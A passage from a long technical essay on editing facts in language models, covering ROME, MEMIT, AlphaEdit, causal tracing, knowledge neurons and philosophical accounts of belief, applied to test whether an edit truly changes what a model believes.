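The search therefore optimises an output. The loss has no term for which language Darrieux spoke at home, whether she would need an interpreter in London, or whether the statement is true. Because the vector has thousands of entries, many different vectors can make the model produce "English" after these prompts, and any of them will do, whether or not it resembles the model's vectors for people who grew up speaking English.

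The key also leaves out the relation. Because ROME averages over random texts, $k_*$ stands for Darrieux in general, and the layer will produce something close to $v_*$ whenever her name appears, even if the prompt is about her films. So $v_*$ has to encode the new language and everything else the layer used to contribute about her. Only the loss term for "Danielle Darrieux is a" encourages this.

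Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, use the same Darrieux example to argue that this way of editing encourages shortcuts. They suspect that editing mostly links the tokens "Darrieux" and "English", with little role for the words between them. They compare it to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an input, such as an image, makes a network give a completely different answer. Both procedures look for the smallest change that produces a chosen output.

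The objective permits a shortcut but doesn't guarantee one, and some results suggest that an edit can change more than the target prediction. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to change Pierre Curie's area of work to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model generated text in which he often collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. Prompted with "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie, who", it generated the claim that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The loss had no term that rewarded mentioning physicians or vaccines. Perhaps the easiest way to make "medicine" likely was to move Curie's vector towards those of medical people, which made these other medical associations likely too. But these are a few selected continuations, and the loss would have been just as low if the model had not produced them.

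### Many facts at once

ROME writes one fact at a time, and later edits can damage earlier ones. MEMIT is its successor for large batches. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, put the new keys into the columns of a matrix $K_1$ and the differences between the desired and current values into $R$. They then solve one least-squares problem for the old and new pairs together:

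$$\Delta = R K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change to the layer's weights and $C_0$ is a scaled version of the covariance of old keys. The larger its scale, the more the update favours old facts over new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) sums up the difference between the methods: ROME requires the new pair to fit exactly, while MEMIT only tries to make the error small. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity matrix, MEMIT's formula would move the value for $(1, 0)$ only halfway, from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.5, 1)$.

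MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8, again by choosing one that makes the new answer likely. It then writes a sixth of the required change into layer 3, reruns the model, writes a fifth of what remains into layer 4, and continues this way until it writes all of the remaining change into layer 8.

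Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT with 10,000 real facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. GPT-J gave the right answer for 26.4% of them before editing and 96.7% after, and its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, accuracy on the edited facts fell to 21.0%, lower than with no editing, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

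Keeping a model up to date requires writing facts one after another, which is harder than writing them all in one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a test in which MEMIT was used to make up to 2,000 single edits to GPT-J. The model forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT, but even with MEMIT its score on neighbouring facts declined continuously.

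Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to stop this by limiting the directions in which an update can act. They collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts into a matrix $K_0$ and build a projection matrix $P$ onto the directions that these keys do not use, which is called the null space. Multiplying an update $\Delta$ by $P$ before adding it gives $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, and therefore

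$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = W K_0$$

so the layer's output for the preserved keys stays exactly the same. In the two-dimensional example, one could protect the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ completely and still move $(1, 0)$ to its new value. The unprotected key $(0, 1)$ would then change even more than before, from $(0, 1)$ to $(0.75, -0.5)$. (This leaves out a term in AlphaEdit that keeps updates small.) And if someone wanted to protect both $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$, there would be no free direction left in the plane, and no edit would be possible.

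Real layers have a similar problem, because the 100,000 sampled keys far outnumber the dimensions they share and use almost every direction a little. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the sampled keys use it, is below 0.01. This makes the guarantee approximate, and it covers only keys like those in the sample.

After 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, models edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer a higher probability than the original on 98.9% of the edited prompts and 94.2% of paraphrases, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. On neighbouring subjects, AlphaEdit scored 67.9% and MEMIT 51.6%, down from 89.5% before editing, so even with AlphaEdit's projection the edits affected many facts they should have left alone. MEMIT's poor performance also depends on the model, since it scored 98.6% on edited prompts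 in the same test on GPT-J.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, attribute such damage to the way all these methods add one update after another to the same matrix. The additions gradually increase its norm, which measures the overall size of its entries, and its condition number, the ratio between the most and the least it can stretch a vector. They found that AlphaEdit slows this increase but that the matrix still deteriorates after many edits. Their method multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal one, which rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them, so both measures stay the same.

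MEMIT, AlphaEdit and the orthogonal method are better than ROME at writing many values without disturbing others, but they all still use values chosen to make the new answer likely. Fang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both take these target vectors from the earlier methods. Editing methods could keep getting better at writing values without making the edited facts any more like knowledge.

### How causal tracing led to the middle layers

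Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit by running causal tracing on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. The model gave the correct answer an average probability of 27.0%, which fell to 8.5% when they added noise to the subject's name. Restoring a single clean vector at the last token of the subject, around layer 15 of 48, brought back 8.7 of the lost 18.6 percentage points on average. A strong effect at the prompt's final token was unsurprising, since the model's answer comes from that position, but such a large effect so early in the prompt was a surprise.

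To find out which components were responsible, they restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. They also restored a clean vector while freezing the later MLP outputs at that token to their noisy values. Clean vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. This suggests that the model's answer depends on how the MLP layers in between process the subject's vector. Freezing attention in the same way made no comparable difference.

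Restoring the MLP output of just one layer had almost no effect, so the researchers restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. This suggests that recall is spread over many layers, although ROME edits only one. The important token was also not always the last one in the subject. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it was "Mitsubishi".

They then used ROME to check the tracing results by editing facts at different layers and tokens. Edits generalised best at the last subject token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Since tracing had pointed to the same region, they saw this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. But they also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If that is true, a successful edit at layer 18 doesn't show that layer 18 had stored the original fact.

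Choosing layers this way is still common. *Moir* (2026) describes an editing method that selects a band of layers for each of six models by tracing 100 CounterFact prompts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, where the effects of freezing the MLP layers and freezing attention differ most.

### Does tracing a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether editing also works better at the layers where tracing locates a fact when facts are considered individually. If so, a fact that tracing locates around layer 5 should be easier to edit at that layer, and one located around layer 17 should be easier to edit there.

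They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. When they traced each one, many peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to edit every fact at nine different layers, from the first to the last. Their measure of success, the rewrite score, is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

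$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o^*) - p_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o^*)}$$

If an edit raised the probability of "English" from 0.2 to 0.9, the rewrite score would be 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. The tracing effect is also a fraction, where 1 means that restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers recovered all of the lost probability.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits were very slightly less successful where tracing had found more of the fact. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In regressions, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

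These two percentages are less decisive than they look. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so there was very little variation among those layers to explain. Most of the 94.7% is presumably the difference between the last layer and the rest. An edit at the subject's name in the last layer has to fail regardless of what that layer stores, because no later attention head can carry the change to the end of the prompt.

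The study's other tests are more convincing. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and with different goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. In these tests the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They also designed an artificial task, Fact Forcing, to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. The editor had to make the model give the correct answer when noise was added to the subject's name. With fine-tuning on this task, tracing was significantly related to success but added only about 3 percentage points. Results with paraphrases, neighbouring facts, GPT-2 XL and zsRE were similar.

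Editing can work in a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact, and Hase and colleagues suggest that this is because an edit in one layer can override information from several others. Such an override is possible because the model adds its layers' contributions together. Suppose that layer 5 raises the logit of "French" by 4 relative to "English" and that layer 9 contributes nothing to the comparison. If an edit makes layer 9 raise "English" by 6 relative to "French", "English" ends up ahead by 2, even though layer 5 still adds as much support for "French" as before.

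A successful edit shows that changing a layer is enough to alter the answer, but it doesn't follow that the fact was stored there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this kind of inference for model behaviour in general, rather than for single facts. They adapted methods for aligning language models to find the best possible edit at a given set of locations. In one case, editing randomly chosen locations changed the model's behaviour as effectively as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful local edit is "little to no evidence" that the location encodes the behaviour.

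*LACUNA* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, points out that checking one localisation method against another is circular. Two methods can agree and still both be wrong, because nobody has an independent record of where an ordinary model stores its facts. *LACUNA* avoids this problem by choosing which parameters will hold certain information before the model learns it. Researchers can then check whether a localisation method finds the right parameters, at least in a model trained in this unusual way.

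Tracing results can also vary with the wording of the prompt. In tests with *KnowledgeDebugger*, causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". It seems unlikely that the model stores three copies of the fact and uses a different one for each phrasing, so this method probably can't locate a fact to a single layer.

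Tracing may still help find a good region to edit on average. In 2026, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared tracing results with editing success across groups of layers in two models that fill in blanks. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well in many layers with weak tracing effects. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with causal tracing in both models, so a faulty trace does not explain the low correlation in Dream.

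Results from models that also process sound or images are more favourable to tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that editing at layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects gave better and more specific edits. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers in Gemma 3. Choosing layers by tracing raised the edit success rate only from 94.8% to 95.2%, but it raised a stricter measure of generalisation from 70.9% to 75.0%. However, the last few layers are a weak baseline, given how badly editing the last layer worked in GPT-J.

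These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Tracing many facts can show roughly which part of a model is worth editing, and trying each layer in turn could identify the same part. There is much less reason to think that tracing one fact shows where to edit it.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that a fact depends on typically two to five "knowledge neurons" in the MLP layers. They scored each neuron by how strongly the probability of the answer responds as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value. Setting the highest-scoring neurons to zero made the correct answer less likely and had little effect on other words.

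Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same procedure to grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in whether a word such as "this" or "those" agrees with its noun, as in "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, an older language model from Google, the procedure picked the same neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. When the researchers set that neuron to zero, other plural words such as "both" and "several" also became less likely. By the measures used for facts, the grammatical plural was as localised as the facts.

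But the neuron did not control the choice, since setting it to zero changed the model's preferred word in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues also cite tests on two datasets and two models in which editing facts through knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which is grammatical with singular nouns ("scattered rioting") but more common with plural ones. They therefore think that MLP weights store patterns in how words are used, which they call "token expression patterns", rather than knowledge.

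Part of this disagreement is about the word "knowledge", since someone could reply that knowing a language largely consists of such patterns. But the experiment shows that a search for influential neurons will find a few for almost anything, including things nobody would call a fact, so finding them is weak evidence that a fact is stored in them.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME. They edited GPT-2 XL so that, for a toothache, one should see a lawyer instead of a dentist. The edited model recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but still a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". This fits ROME's formula, because ROME writes its value under a key computed from the word "toothache", and another name for the same thing can have quite a different key. After an edit making Rome the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". This result is less informative,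 since models often fail to reverse facts they learned in ordinary training, and Rome would still be the capital of Italy.

Niu and colleagues accept what Hase and colleagues found about causal tracing but object to their suggestion that understanding a model better may not help anyone change it. Niu and colleagues think the problem is that editors have looked only at MLP weights and ignored the rest of the process, including attention.

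### Choosing layers by what they do

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They argue that causal tracing selects the wrong components to edit. It ranks components by their effect on the answer, which favours those that extract a fact from the subject's vector and turn it into a word. If an editor changes only those components, the original fact is still in the vector, and the model may still retrieve it by a different route when a question is in another format. They propose editing the earlier MLP layers that look up facts about the subject.

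Guo and colleagues tried this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One dataset contained 1,567 athletes and their sports, and came from the Google DeepMind team's attempt to explain how a model recalls an athlete's sport. To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained probes to read the sport from each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. This was straightforward because there were only three sports. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so they used a form of patching instead. They first identified the components that affect the answer directly, and then the MLP layers that contribute most through those components.

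They edited 16 or 64 facts at a time by fine-tuning the lookup components and freezing all other weights. They trained for the new answers, correct answers to other facts in the dataset, and good predictions on ordinary text. For comparison, they also fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing, randomly chosen components, all the MLP layers, and the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random selections had the same number of parameters, so any difference in their results came from where the weights were.

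Most of the methods worked on the original prompts. When the researchers turned the athlete questions into multiple-choice ones, models edited in the lookup layers chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than any others. They also did best on multiple-choice questions and paraphrases for CounterFact. Their advantage was much smaller on a task where the model had to learn that every player of one sport now played golf.

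Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half of the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. If the edits had removed the information, this should not help much, because knowing one athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The test was informative only for the individual athletes, because with CounterFact, retraining recovered almost nothing whichever components they had edited.

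Finally, they used probes to see which sport the models represented internally. In models edited using causal tracing, probes in the early layers still found the original sport almost 100% of the time, even though the models now answered with the new one. Editing the lookup layers reduced this rate the most and made the new sport appear earlier. But they had also used probes to choose those layers, so it is not surprising that editing them changed the probe results. The multiple-choice and retraining results do not have this weakness.

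Guo and colleagues present their work as a reply to Hase and colleagues, but it also supports the earlier work, because edits guided by causal tracing were often no better than edits to the whole model. Edits held up better under rephrased questions when Guo and colleagues chose layers according to the job those layers seem to do. They used the same layers for a whole set of facts, so this result does not show that one can locate a particular fact and edit it there. They also used fine-tuning with examples of facts to preserve, so it remains open whether ROME's formula would benefit as much from the same choice of layers.

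## What would count as a genuine change of knowledge?

Guo and colleagues judged their edits by the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, by how much of the old information retraining recovered, and by what information probes could extract from the model's layers. A model could give the new answer to every question while a probe still found the old one, and researchers would have to decide which result mattered more. That depends on what it means for a model to know or believe something. Philosophers have long argued about the same question for people and animals, and their main answers suggest different tests for an edit.

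### Knowledge or belief?

Even a perfect Darrieux edit can't give the model knowledge in the ordinary sense, because the new claim is false and nobody can know a falsehood. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) observes that almost all evaluations use such edits, measuring how well a method turns true answers into false ones. These evaluations show little about how well a method corrects errors, and there is earlier evidence that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistake.

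"Belief" is a better word for what these edits aim to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that philosophers use the word to mean taking something to be true. The word doesn't imply doubt or conscious thought, and a belief can be false.

For edits that install true facts, it still matters what knowledge requires besides truth. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compared five definitions from philosophy and worked out what each would mean for a language model:

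- a true belief that fits with everything else the model believes
- a true belief that the model can justify, for example with sound reasoning or a source in its training data
- a true belief that comes from intellectual virtue, which for a model means that only truthfulness led to it
- a belief that leads to correct predictions about relevant matters
- a basic state that nobody can break down into belief plus something else, which for a model means that the fact is in its "knowledge bank"

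They also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. The virtue definition was the most popular among philosophers, with 62% agreeing, and 57% of computer scientists also agreed with it. A ROME edit would not meet this definition even when it corrected a real error, because ROME searches for a new value regardless of whether the requested answer is true.

The true-belief definition is the closest to what editing researchers test. In its strict version, a model believes $p$ only if it is confident of $p$ and of everything that follows from $p$, and believes nothing that implies $p$ is false. Fierro and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed that they are mammals and have fur, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Those two answers together imply that platypuses aren't mammals,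 so by the strict definition the model doesn't know that they are.

Most people would probably fail this test on some topic, and here a fact from ordinary training failed it, so it would be odd to demand more of an edit. The definition based on predictions is easier to meet because it covers only relevant consequences and allows exceptions, and Llama meets it. Fierro and colleagues also point out an inconsistency in editing research. Researchers usually say that a model knows the original fact if it completes one sentence correctly, but they also test the edited fact on paraphrases.

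### Belief as behaviour

Dispositionalists hold that believing something depends on how one would act in various situations. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a version by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which people believe $P$ if they are inclined to do what would generally get them what they want in a world where $P$ and their other beliefs are true. A model that believed Darrieux's mother tongue was English would answer "English" when asked about it, and would also have her speak her first words in English if someone asked for a scene from her childhood.

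Dennett (1981) defends a related view in *True Believers*. To predict what a system will do, one can treat it as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and assume that it will act on them. Dennett calls this the intentional strategy, or taking the intentional stance. On this view, if one can reliably predict a wide range of the system's behaviour this way, then the system has beliefs, and it believes that $p$ if the most predictive interpretation includes the belief that $p$.

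The word "predictive" rules out trivial cases. We could say that a lectern stays still because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this predicts nothing we didn't already know. Similarly, if an edited model answers "English" only to the prompt used for the edit, saying that it believes the new fact adds nothing to the observation that it gives this answer.

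Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into an experiment, though not one on edited models. They put 16 different requests to various models about each of 500 cases in three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For each case they inferred a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and assumed that it governed each yes-or-no decision through

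$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z)$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$. They estimated $z$ from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, and a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable. An editor could apply the same test to a new fact by asking whether one degree of belief, inferred from some questions about Darrieux, predicts the answers to the rest.

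The main objection is that two systems can behave alike for very different reasons. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, so two systems could differ in intelligence even if they would behave identically in every possible situation. His best-known example is a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would but lacks intelligence because it only looks up stored replies. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence.

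Behaviour also depends on what else a system believes and wants. Someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. This is a practical problem with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that they readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model may therefore answer "English" because it is playing a role. Hase and colleagues discuss the more radical idea that a language model has no beliefs of its own and only simulates the people whose text it learned from. If so, it is unclear whose belief an edit changes, and the new answer might disappear when the context calls for a different character.

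### Belief as an internal state

Representationalists hold that believing a fact requires an internal representation of it that plays the right role in the believer's thinking. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who criticise dispositionalism, describe beliefs as relations to structured mental representations.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, have a more practical reason to look inside. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not want money. On the other hand, researchers can read and change every number inside it. They therefore look for an internal marker of truth, something that distinguishes the statements a model takes to be true from those it takes to be false. They set four conditions for calling it belief-like, each of which a model can meet to a greater or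 lesser degree:

1. *Accuracy.* The marker should usually be right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs.
2. *Coherence.* It should respect logic and meaning. If it marks a statement as true, it should mark the negation as false and a paraphrase as true.
3. *Uniformity.* Researchers should be able to read it in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
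4. *Use.* The model should use the marker when it works out what to output.

Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use are each not enough alone. A marker for "true and easy to verify online" would be just as accurate as one for truth on most test sets, because researchers can build those sets only from well-settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested some probes that identified true statements with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%. Coherence has a similar weakness, since a marker for "most Westerners believe this" could also be coherent. Uniformity makes a marker convenient for researchers, but a model could track truth differently for each subject. Use is difficult to test because nobody fully knows how a model chooses its output. Researchers can change the marker and see whether the answer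 changes as expected, but a liar and an honest speaker would use the same belief differently.

These conditions don't apply directly to the Darrieux edit, because the edited statement is false and an accurate marker should label it false. A researcher would have to first establish that the marker is accurate on pretrained facts, then check whether it now labels the edited statement true. This relies on uniformity, because a marker that works for pretrained facts might not work for edited ones. Coherence would require the marker to label "Darrieux's mother tongue is not English" false. To test use, the researcher could reverse the marker and see whether the model stopped acting on the edited statement.

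The usual objection to representationalism is that its standard for belief may be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan and behaves in every way like a person with ordinary beliefs. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we know nothing about what is in his head. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require an internal representation, but they defend their own as a useful standard for language models, whose behaviour is weaker evidence of belief than a person's.

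### Comparing an edit with a pretrained fact

Another approach is to compare how the model treats the edited fact with how it treats facts it learned in training. This comparison doesn't require a theory of belief and can cover both behaviour and internal vectors. *Believe It or Not* (2025), for example, measures how deeply models believe facts that researchers have implanted. If a model contradicts itself about platypuses, which it learned about in training, a similar contradiction about an edited fact isn't a sign that the edit is superficial.

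An edit can match a pretrained fact simply because the model handles both badly. If language models have no beliefs, a perfect match would show only that the edited fact is as good as the others. The result also depends on which facts researchers choose for comparison. "Paris is in France" appears constantly in training text and agrees with related facts, whereas "Darrieux's mother tongue was English" conflicts with an older answer and with other facts that suggest French. A fairer comparison might be a mistake the model learned in training, or a fact about an equally obscure person.

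### Moving the Space Needle

All three approaches expect a new belief to affect others, so a tester has to know which ones. One of the examples in Hase and colleagues is an edit that places the Space Needle, Seattle's observation tower, in London. Some consequences are clear, such as that the tower is now in the United Kingdom (assuming the edit doesn't mean London, Ontario). Others depend on how it came to be there:

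| Question | If someone moved it last year | If it had always been in London |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in? | United Kingdom | United Kingdom |
| Where was it in 1970? | Seattle | London |
| Is it in photographs of Seattle from 1990? | Yes | No |
| Which city held the 1962 World's Fair, for which Seattle built it? | Seattle | Seattle, or perhaps London |

The edit request doesn't settle whether the Space Needle was moved to London or was built there. A person who heard the claim could ask who was making it and how they knew, but an editing method usually receives only the prompt "The Space Needle is in" and the answer "London". Philosophers have suggested choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is hard to judge which that is here. Moving a tower across an ocean is a strange event, while building it in London would change decades of history. If an edited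 model still places the tower in Seattle in 1970, the edit may have failed to carry over to facts about the past, or the model may represent the tower as having moved since then.

What follows from a claim also depends on what the model already believes, so two rational agents with different beliefs can draw different conclusions from it. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give another example in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, where they ask what should follow if Reggie Miller, instead of Michael Jordan, had been the NBA's most valuable player in 1998. Miller might have played for Jordan's team, the Chicago Bulls, or the Bulls might never have reached the finals.

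Benchmarks sometimes treat one answer as correct even when the edit doesn't determine it. In an example from *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026), researchers change the citizenship of the actress Valerie Hobson and then ask about her husband's nationality. The expected answer comes from a rule that spouses share a nationality. Many couples don't, so a model could be marked wrong because it reasoned well.

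The difficulty also concerns how beliefs are stored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two pictures. If beliefs are like a map, moving a mountain north automatically changes its distance from everything else. If they are like a list of sentences, changing one leaves the rest alone until the believer works out the consequences. Editors often hope that a model's beliefs work like a map, but they may work more like a list. Hase and colleagues see little reason to expect that a few steps of training on one new answer would make a model rationally revise its other beliefs, since ordinary training doesn't teach it to revise beliefs as the world changes. They cite some evidence, though, that models learn more from reliable sources, which may be an early form of this ability.

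### A test against an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which they could calculate the right degree of belief. They took people, places and other things from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about 100,000 facts. Some facts made others more likely; for example, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. They then trained a Transformer with 83 million parameters on this text until it had memorised over 90% of the facts.

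For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. This model counts how often each claim appears and updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory. To find a person's probable occupation, it considers every place they might have studied:

$$p(\text{job} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school} \mid \text{person})$$

Suppose that after an edit, a model assigns 95% probability to a person having studied at a school where 60% of people become politicians, and the remaining 5% to a school where 10% do. The probability that this person is a politician is then $0.95 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.1$, or about 58%. The Bayesian model treated each edit as strong but finite evidence, equal in one setting to 1,000 new observations.

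Each edit fine-tuned the Transformer with a rank-one change to the same kind of MLP matrix that ROME rewrites. Over 5,000 test cases, the edited Transformer gave the new answer to the edited prompt 100% of the time, and facts about other subjects hardly changed. The important cases were those in which the edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a second question about the same subject. The Transformer agreed with the Bayesian model on 97% of these second questions before the edits and on 1% afterwards. For example, one edit changed the Transformer's answer about where Grace Stone Coates had studied. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the Transformer did not make this inference.

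This result doesn't show that the edits were worse than ordinary learning. The Transformer could have memorised each person's school and occupation separately without ever inferring one from the other, in which case changing the school would not be expected to affect the occupation. A comparison with pretrained facts would require evidence that the model made such inferences before the edit. The model also made large errors on statements with "not", "and" and "or" before the edits, and these errors barely changed afterwards, although it did become less consistent about whether the edited sentence "is true". Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, and they tested only one editing method.

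### When is incoherence a fault?

It is also unclear whether a language model ought to be coherent. In *Are language models rational?* (2024), a paper from the same group, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational but a toaster isn't, because standards of rationality don't apply to it.

They argue that a model trained only to predict text is like the toaster in this respect. Its internal states are defective only if they lead to bad predictions of the text, whereas a belief is defective if it is false. The text contains contradictions, so a good model of it may have to reproduce them. If developers then train the model to be truthful, for example by rewarding answers that people rate as true, part of the purpose of its internal states is to be true, and contradictions count against them.

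This also gives a standard for edits. To the model, an edit is an outside interference and not a response to evidence, so the change can't be rational or irrational. But if the model aims at truth, its beliefs ought to be coherent afterwards, however it came to have them. Hofweber and colleagues measure the strength of a belief $p$ by asking "Is it the case that $p$?" and comparing the total probability of all affirmative answers, $as(p)$, with that of all negative ones, $ds(p)$:

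$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If an edited model gives 60% to "yes" and similar answers when asked whether Darrieux's mother tongue is English, 20% to "no" and similar answers, and the rest to evasions, its degree of belief is 0.75. It should then have a degree of belief of 0.25 that her mother tongue is not English. (This measure assumes that the model isn't lying.)

On this view, much of the evidence about edits comes from models that had no obligation to be coherent, including GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the small Transformer in the Bayesian test. Herrmann and Levinstein are wary of drawing conclusions about belief from a model's training goal, because evolution selected humans for reproduction and humans still track the truth in many areas where it is useful. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this and reply that a state can track truth without being defective when it is false. The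 disagreement matters less to someone who wants to use an edited model, since contradictory answers are a nuisance whether or not they count as a defect in the model. But it affects how the contradictions are diagnosed. Even in a model trained to be truthful, a contradiction after an edit may come from contradictory training text instead of the edit.

### Three difficult cases

Suppose an edited model answers "English" to "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "French" to every other wording. It doesn't count as a believer by Dennett's standard, for the same reason the lectern doesn't, and it fails Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition if its internal marker also changes with the wording. The edit doesn't automatically fail the comparison with pretrained facts, because models sometimes give different answers to two wordings of a question about a pretrained fact. It would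 pass only if comparable pretrained facts were just as sensitive to wording, which is unlikely.

A harder case is a model that answers every question correctly but in an unusual way. For example, an editor might attach a separate program that recognises any question to which Darrieux's mother tongue is relevant and supplies the right reply. By Dennett's standard, the whole system believes the new fact, but by Block's argument, the way it produces its answers could still disqualify it. It would fail a comparison of internal states with pretrained facts, and also the use condition if the program bypassed the model's own marker of truth. Smaller differences in route are weaker evidence, since even a pretrained fact may have no single normal route. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, reached "Austin" by two routes at once. Dennett also argues that the more varied a system's behaviour is, the more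 its success constrains what can be going on inside it. A trick that worked on every possible question about Darrieux would need to be very elaborate. In practice, researchers test a limited number of questions, and an unusual route is a reason to suspect that the model will fail on others.

Finally, an unedited model may read in its prompt that Darrieux's mother tongue is English. It may then behave as a believer would for the rest of the conversation, and Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model can update its beliefs temporarily. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the underlying model from an instance of it processing a particular text, and find that an instance's beliefs can change as it reasons. So the instance may believe the new fact while the underlying model does not. The instance may also only be pretending, which an editor could test by asking it to stop any pretence and answer truthfully.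 Either way, the change fails the comparison with a pretrained fact, which would still be there in the next conversation. But unlike the usual editing request, a prompt can also tell the model who is making the claim and why it should believe them.

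## Why do high scores on the edited prompts not settle the question?

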